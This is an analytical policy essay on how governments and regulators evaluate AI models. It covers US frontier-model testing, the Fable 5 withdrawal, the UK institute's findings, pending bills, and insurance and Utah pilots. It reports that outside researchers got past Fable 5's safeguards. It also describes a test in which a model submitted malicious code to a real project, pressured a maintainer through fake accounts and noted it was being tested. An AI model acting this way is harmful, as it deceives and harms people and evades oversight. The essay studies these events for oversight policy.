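Private evaluators inside AI companies can examine only what each company agrees to show them. The US government also tests models before release, and it has legal powers over the companies that no private evaluator has. Its program is formally a voluntary, non-binding pilot, but since June 2026 companies have had good reason to expect that refusing a government request could have serious consequences.

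### From the 2024 agreements to the 2026 framework

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department access to their major new models before and after release. The department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did the testing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements left out some leading companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced renegotiated versions and new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The same month, the department removed details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI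 the AI agency we need*.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners may get the model before the public does, so the government could see it well over a month before general release. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, under a draft of the order the government would have asked for up to 90 days of access before public release, which industry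 representatives argued would slow them down.

Trump also included a clause that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, the White House went over the final version with a select group of companies. It did not let them scan or photograph it, Axios learned, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

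### What the tests measure

The order concerns AI models' hacking ability. Several agencies had to develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, then decides which models meet that threshold.

The NSA's threshold for which models the framework covers is secret, but OpenAI's tests show why it matters. To take over a web browser, a hacker typically finds a bug, turns it into a building block that gives some control over the program, and combines several building blocks into a complete attack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the model found bugs and building blocks in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete attack on its own. A threshold set at finding bugs could cover many models, while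 one set at complete attacks might not have covered even GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considered its most capable model for cybersecurity.

Government testers also examine safeguards, which the order's classified tests of ability don't measure. A model may be excellent at hacking and still refuse nearly all requests to attack anything, so a developer could get a worrying result on the ability tests and a good one on the safeguard tests.

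CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, but only about $15 million to spend this year. No company or agency has to act on its findings. Under the framework, various administration officials, rather than a single office, will review models, Axios reported. The government will keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them.

The tests leave out much that the public might want to know. The Congressional Research Service observes that federal policy has shifted from safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. Under such a framework, a company could truthfully answer every question about hacking without having to discuss whether its model deceives users.

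### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

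The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure, because every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

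The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own assessment. In June, the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

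The government did not publish its directive to Anthropic either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely authority. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

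Cooperating in tests did not protect Anthropic from a penalty. Before releasing Fable 5, it worked for weeks with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to attack the model's safeguards. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to penalize the company, which came out of a struggle between officials and business leaders with access to the president.

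This could make companies less willing to admit weaknesses. Suppose a company finds a way around its own safeguards, and a forced withdrawal would cost it $100 million. If reporting the problem carries a 10% chance of withdrawal, the expected cost is $10 million. If the company stays silent, an outsider may have a 20% chance of finding and reporting the problem. The chance of withdrawal would then be 30%, because the government would be less forgiving, so the expected cost of silence is $6 million. Reporting becomes cheaper if the chance of outside discovery rises above one in three, or if the government is lenient enough with companies that report. The example ignores the damage an attacker could do in the meantime, which gives a careful company another reason to report.

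Amazon's discovery has probably made companies think outsiders are more likely to expose problems. Afterward, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant ways around its safeguards and to let officials test the fixes. A promise made under these conditions is weaker evidence of a company's willingness to disclose than one made freely, but it may still produce useful reports.

### Is the testing voluntary?

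OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to limit access to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI agreed but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

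CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model widely on July 9. When Axios reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said decisions on when and how to release a model "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right about the order, which requires no license and sets no penalty for declining a test. The government used a separate law against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

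In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the voluntary testing framework a "de facto" licensing system. Conner bases this on events in June, when the government forced one leading company to withdraw its models and got another to delay a release, within weeks of an order that disclaimed licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

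Officials' statements give this argument some support. While Fable 5 was offline, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the model would return to general release, according to InfoQ (2026). When it returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to a set of security commitments. A company that can sell its product only after fixing a fault, making promises and getting an official's approval is in much the same position as one applying for a license.

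But this shows only that Anthropic needed permission while the export controls applied. A better test of the wider claim would be a company declining to join the framework and releasing a powerful model anyway. No company has publicly done this, perhaps because none wants to risk the consequences. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

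In one respect, the arrangement gives companies less protection than an ordinary license would. An applicant for a license can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal, but an AI company can't tell what test result would lead to a restriction or which official would impose it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The ECB's cyber test could also have consequences, but banks knew that these would come through a yearly review.

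### What secrecy does to the information

Outsiders don't know the threshold for a covered model, the list of trusted partners or how the government judges a model. Semafor pointed out that companies the White House hadn't briefed might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms.

On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act. It sought the framework, the participating companies' names and the program's legal authority, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

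The government has good security reasons for withholding the tests themselves. Criminals could use detailed results to choose which model to use for an attack and which safeguards to try to get around. A company that had the questions could train its model to fail those particular tasks and stay below the threshold. Confidentiality also makes it safer for a company to show the government an unreleased product.

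Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) that the government could withhold them without hiding the whole process. For example, it could safely publish the definition of a covered model and the general criteria. He sees evaluation as a way for a second party to tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are sound, which it can't do if the public doesn't know who the evaluators are or what they found. He also argues that secrecy invites suspicion that companies pass because of political connections.

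Londoño's distinction is persuasive, and the way the White House has shared the framework strengthens his case. The companies are the ones that could game the tests, and some of them have seen the framework, so hiding it from the public does little to prevent gaming. The classified tests may, however, contain more than the White House showed those companies.

Withholding the list of participants lets a company with an embarrassing result appear never to have taken part, which is the problem in Dye's disclosure model.

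Axios reported in September that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face before they were released.

The testers' independence is uncertain too. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the testing center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Closer contact with the White House could get technical findings to decision-makers faster, which would have been useful in June. But it could also lead companies to focus on persuading political officials instead of answering the testers' questions.

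Outsiders cannot yet tell whether companies are candid with the testers, because that would require comparing what a company told the government with what government testers found, and neither is public. Anthropic and OpenAI have described cooperating by providing early access and technical staff. But a company could provide a model without mentioning a weakness its employees had found, or submit a version with stronger safeguards than the one it later sells. No public evidence shows that any company has done either, but this is not reassuring because such evidence would be secret.

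### What the UK institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests companies' models without direct regulatory powers, but it publishes some of its findings. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, released in October 2026, describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off, and it reported that no harm resulted.

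The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. But when researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

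Readers can learn much more from this than from a statement that a model passed. The institute named the model, described the conditions and published an episode that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. Anthropic published its own assessment in October, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Outsiders can therefore compare the company's account of the event with a public tester's, which they can't do for any test under the American framework.

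Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by CAISI. The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it may have found more. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies left out of the system cards.

The British record also has gaps. The institute depends on companies' cooperation and may withhold findings that would help attackers or damage its relationships with them. Its reports show that a government can publish unfavorable results about a named model and keep working with the developer, but they don't show how many such results the institute has left out.

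### The bills before Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the current framework and two earlier proposals, which Transformer described in July.

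| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Current framework | Government officials, if the company agrees | No stated penalty; export controls remain available |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, with a permanent legal basis and up to $20 million a year | No new penalty |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Independent auditors licensed by CAISI; every leading developer must have one | Companies could ignore the auditor's recommendations |
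| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | A new regulator would set up evaluations | Government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | A new regulator would set up evaluations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Blocking, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

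A new law would state the regulator's powers publicly, so companies and customers would at least know what the government could do. How much they learned about particular models would depend on what Congress required the regulator or the companies to publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research differed from its private one.

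The SAFE AI Act would improve evaluators' access the most. Government evaluators would not need the company's permission to stay, unlike the private assessors now at Anthropic and OpenAI. Liability, much like a warranty, would make exaggerated safety claims more expensive. But it could also make developers more reluctant to write down problems, because a court might later read those records.

Under the MONITOR Act, each evaluation would decide whether a company could sell its product. Companies would no longer have to guess whether a bad result had consequences, but they would have a much stronger motive to distort their answers, as European banks may have done when stress tests influenced their capital. The regulator would therefore need to run its own tests rather than rely on the companies' results. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill that would have made it much harder for the government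 to intervene. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

None of these proposals is law, and their sponsors will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still normally need Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if that happened immediately, government evaluators would probably not begin work inside the companies before mid-2028.

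## State and sector pilots for companies that use AI

Many more companies use AI than develop it, and their decisions can affect people directly, as when an insurer turns down a claim. Regulators of these companies often have an advantage over the officials who test AI developers' models, because they already license and examine the companies they oversee. In 2026, twelve US states tried out a common set of questions about insurers' use of AI. Utah instead set aside certain rules for companies that agreed to supply data.

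The insurance questions come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which state regulators use to coordinate their work. According to meeting papers from the NAIC (2026), the pilot began in March and was due to run through September, though some states expected to finish later. Some states asked insurers the questions during examinations they had already planned, while others sent a separate questionnaire. States could also change or add questions. In December 2025, regulators expected ten insurers to take part, according to *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025).

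The NAIC first called the document the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed it a "supplement" because the old name caused confusion. The document gives examiners a standard way to ask for evidence. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that it isn't a certification, a rating or a new law.

### What an insurer must count and describe

The fifth version, which the NAIC scheduled for public comment in September 2026, has four exhibits. The details below come from the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

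| Exhibit | What the regulator asks for | What an insurer may have to start recording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers of AI systems and models in 13 areas of business, and a list of the models | Every model in use, with its effect on customers and on the company's finances |
| B | How the company governs AI, as a narrative or a checklist | Complaints caused by AI, staff cuts linked to it, and whether independent staff test the models |
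| C | 15 details about each high-risk model | Each model's limitations, its last test date and any decline in its performance |
| D | The source and use of 24 named types of data, from driving behavior to social media | Where each input came from, including data bought from vendors |

Exhibit A alone has room for 104 counts. It counts generative AI separately from generalized linear models, which are standard statistical formulas that can, for example, relate a driver's age to the chance of an accident. Without this distinction, an insurer with 50 pricing formulas would look the same as one with 50 AI agents.

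The counts still don't show how much each model is used. A model that handles 50 claims a year counts the same as one that handles five million. In Exhibit B, insurers state whether an AI system handles a high volume of transactions, but not how many. Exhibit C similarly includes a prompt to "discuss" how an insurer tests a model for accuracy and unfair discrimination, but no explicit request for the results. The test date is useful because an insurer that has avoided testing a model has no date to give.

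Insurers also have some freedom to decide which models to report, because the regulator can either set the threshold for a "material" financial effect or let the company choose its own. Suppose an insurer has 30 models that each affect at least $1 million a year, but only four that each affect at least $20 million. If it chooses its own threshold, it could truthfully report 30 models or four. The draft requires the insurer to disclose and explain its threshold, so the regulator can at least see that a high one may have excluded many models.

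The company also decides which models are high-risk and so belong in Exhibit C. The list of models lets an examiner check this by asking about a model the company rated as moderate. The list must give each model's risk before controls, so if a model denies claims, an insurer can't rate it as low-risk just because an employee reviews its decisions.

A complete list of models could still miss important changes. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators about tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much computing power for simulated cyberattacks. The models' performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could likewise give an existing model more time, tools or permissions without changing the number of models it uses.

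### The dispute over consequences

Trade groups representing most of the insurance industry objected to the pilot in a joint letter in December 2025. Hilton reports that they called it voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies. They also complained that it had no fixed length, that it might start before they could comment on the final questions, and that companies could apparently face penalties for what they revealed. They asked regulators to make participation voluntary for companies and to use the answers only to develop the tool.

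The regulators met these requests only in part. When an industry representative asked whether the pilot would be mandatory, Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, replied that the NAIC had no authority to bind the states and that each participating state would decide. According to *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advice to insurers from the law firm Foley & Lardner, regulators added in February 2026 that participation could be compulsory in some states and that states would use their examination powers to keep answers confidential. Some regulators were also assuring participants that they would not use the pilot to check compliance.

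The firm still advised insurers to treat a request like the early stage of an examination, and not to assume their answers would be confidential. This was sensible, because examination powers can keep an insurer's answers from the public but also let the regulator follow up on them. Under the September draft, answers should affect the "nature, timing and extent" of an examiner's further work. An insurer that reports a risky model can therefore expect more questions about it, even though no penalty follows automatically. Banks in the ECB's cyber test were in a similar position, except that the ECB told all banks the same thing about consequences, while the assurances given to insurers varied by state.

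Regulators both removed and added material as they revised the drafts. An early version, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, covered reviews of insurance products and policy forms, which the September draft does not mention. One group of insurers wanted the NAIC to delete Exhibit D because filling it in by hand would be too burdensome. Regulators kept it but removed a repetitive column. According to a staff summary of the latest changes, the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, regulators also made the request for a list of models explicit and added questions about vendors' models and how insurers explain AI decisions. Insurers that use the checklist must now cite the document and page that support their answers, which makes false or exaggerated answers easier to catch.

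The NAIC planned two more rounds of comments and a decision on a final version at its November 2026 national meeting. No account of a vote appears to have come out by early December.

Some pilot states have meanwhile taken their own steps. In November California asked insurers for information on their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and be able to halt its unauthorized actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). No public evidence links Connecticut's proposal to what insurers disclosed in the pilot, but insurers that held back for fear of stricter rules (the ratchet effect) may feel that it proves them right.

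### Utah's exchange of relief for data

Utah lets a company test an AI product that existing rules would otherwise prevent or make risky to offer. The FDA does something similar for some medical devices through enforcement relief. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Authorized AI Pilots* listed seven pilots in mid-October 2026, all in health care or emotional support. Two were active, three had not started and two had expired. It also listed agreements with two health systems that could propose pilots later.

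In a Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Normally a licensed professional has to authorize a renewal, so a company that left the decision to software could face action for unlicensed practice. In October 2025 Utah's licensing division agreed not to take such action over renewals that followed an agreed procedure. The relief doesn't cover new prescriptions, controlled drugs or Doctronic's other services.

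In return, Doctronic must report every month, including how often its AI and the reviewing physician agreed. It must have outsiders try to make the system fail, tell patients they are dealing with AI, and not sell their data. The state publishes the signed agreement with a summary, as well as outcome reports for the public. It also publishes any objection from a regulator or professional board, along with the state's reply. State law requires the office that runs the program to audit participants and report to the legislature every year.

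The pilot has three phases, and the state must approve each move to the next. A week before the pilot's first year ended, Doctronic was still in the first phase, in which a practitioner authorizes every request. The state had also tightened the threshold for moving on and removed two drugs from the list. So Utah has not advanced the company automatically, but its summary doesn't show whether the delay is due to Doctronic's results or to general caution.

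The agreement rate that Doctronic reports could be misleading. If a physician would refuse 20 of 1,000 renewal requests, a system that approved all 1,000 would agree with her 98% of the time and miss every dangerous case. The state would learn more from the agreement rate on requests that physicians refuse.

Small trials can also miss rare errors. In a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, a clinician will check Legion Health's first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterward. If the system made an average of one serious error per 1,000 requests, there would be a 78% chance of none in the first 250 and a 29% chance of none in all 1,250. Utah partly allows for this by requiring monthly random checks for the rest of the term.

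Companies also have a reason to underreport problems, because good results bring them closer to operating with less human review, which is presumably much cheaper. In a pilot of AI-written physical therapy plans, any harm to a patient will put the company, Expect Fitness, back under full review. The state will have a live dashboard of these events, which should make them harder to hide than in a monthly report, provided the company records them.

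### The federal bills for financial firms

Congress has considered a much broader exchange for banks and other financial firms. The House Financial Services Committee passed the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act in June 2026, and senators put a similar section in a July bill on digital assets. Under both, a firm would name the rules it wanted a regulator to waive or modify for an AI project and propose another way to comply. The regulator would have to approve the project if it was "more likely than not" to meet the bill's standards.

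This is a low bar, because a regulator that saw a 40% chance of a project falling short would still have to approve it.

In *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a report for Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, Woodall (2026) objects that the application would omit information a regulator needs for an evaluation. A firm would have to describe its project, but not the data its model uses or how the model weighs them. It would have to explain how it planned to manage risks, but not what those risks were or who they might harm. The application would also cover risk assessments, testing and monitoring, where applicable, under the House bill but not the Senate version. Neither bill provides for public comment on applications.

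The House bill's stated purpose is to let firms experiment without "unnecessary or unduly burdensome regulations" or the expectation of enforcement. Applicants would have to explain how their project served the public interest, and regulators could add conditions and would keep their powers against fraud and unsafe practices. Woodall objects that many firms already use AI while following the existing rules, and that a regulator may miss problems in a project it has agreed not to supervise.

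Regulators can reasonably approve an experiment without complete evidence, since the experiment is supposed to produce it, but they then need data while the project is running. Woodall finds that the federal bills do not require ongoing reporting, testing or audits, and that a regulator would have to go to court to withdraw a waiver over an immediate danger to consumers. Utah requires monthly figures and can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

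### What each arrangement encourages

An insurer gains little by answering the NAIC's questions fully. If it isn't sure whether some old pricing formulas count as AI, listing them may bring more questions, while omitting them has no consequence unless an examiner notices. This suggests insurers will answer as narrowly as they can. But examiners can ask for documents and return the next year, and Foley & Lardner also saw the pilot as a chance for insurers to build trust and influence the final questions.

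The public record shows that insurers feared consequences, but their answers are confidential, so it doesn't show whether they kept those answers minimal. The closest evidence is what Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC about his conversations with insurers. Most were keen to describe how AI would improve their work, and their most consistent answer about oversight was that a human was "in the loop". He had seen little documentation. But AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information and lacks a regulator's powers, so insurers may have told their examiners more.

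There is fairly good evidence that companies will accept demanding conditions in return for waivers. The Utah Department of Commerce gets figures on requests, disagreements with clinicians and harm to patients, which are closer to measures of performance than anything the NAIC explicitly requests in its exhibits. The idea that waivers mainly attract companies that expect to look good is still conjecture. Applicants must show that they can supervise the technology and pay for their obligations, which probably excludes some weak companies, but the public list doesn't include companies that Utah turned away or that never applied.

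Regulators could also reward disclosure itself. In November 2026, officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). If a company got leniency only for problems it reported promptly, it would have a reason to admit them. Utah's relief, by contrast, covers the use of the product, so it may discourage companies from reporting problems. The FDA's TEMPO pilot may do the same.

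The insurance pilot could provide better evidence on candor, because some insurers answered during an examination and others answered a separate questionnaire. If the first group reported more models or more untested ones, that would suggest examinations made insurers more forthcoming. But the states chose which method to use, and ten insurers are too few for a reliable comparison. A more useful test would compare each insurer's answers with what examiners later find there.
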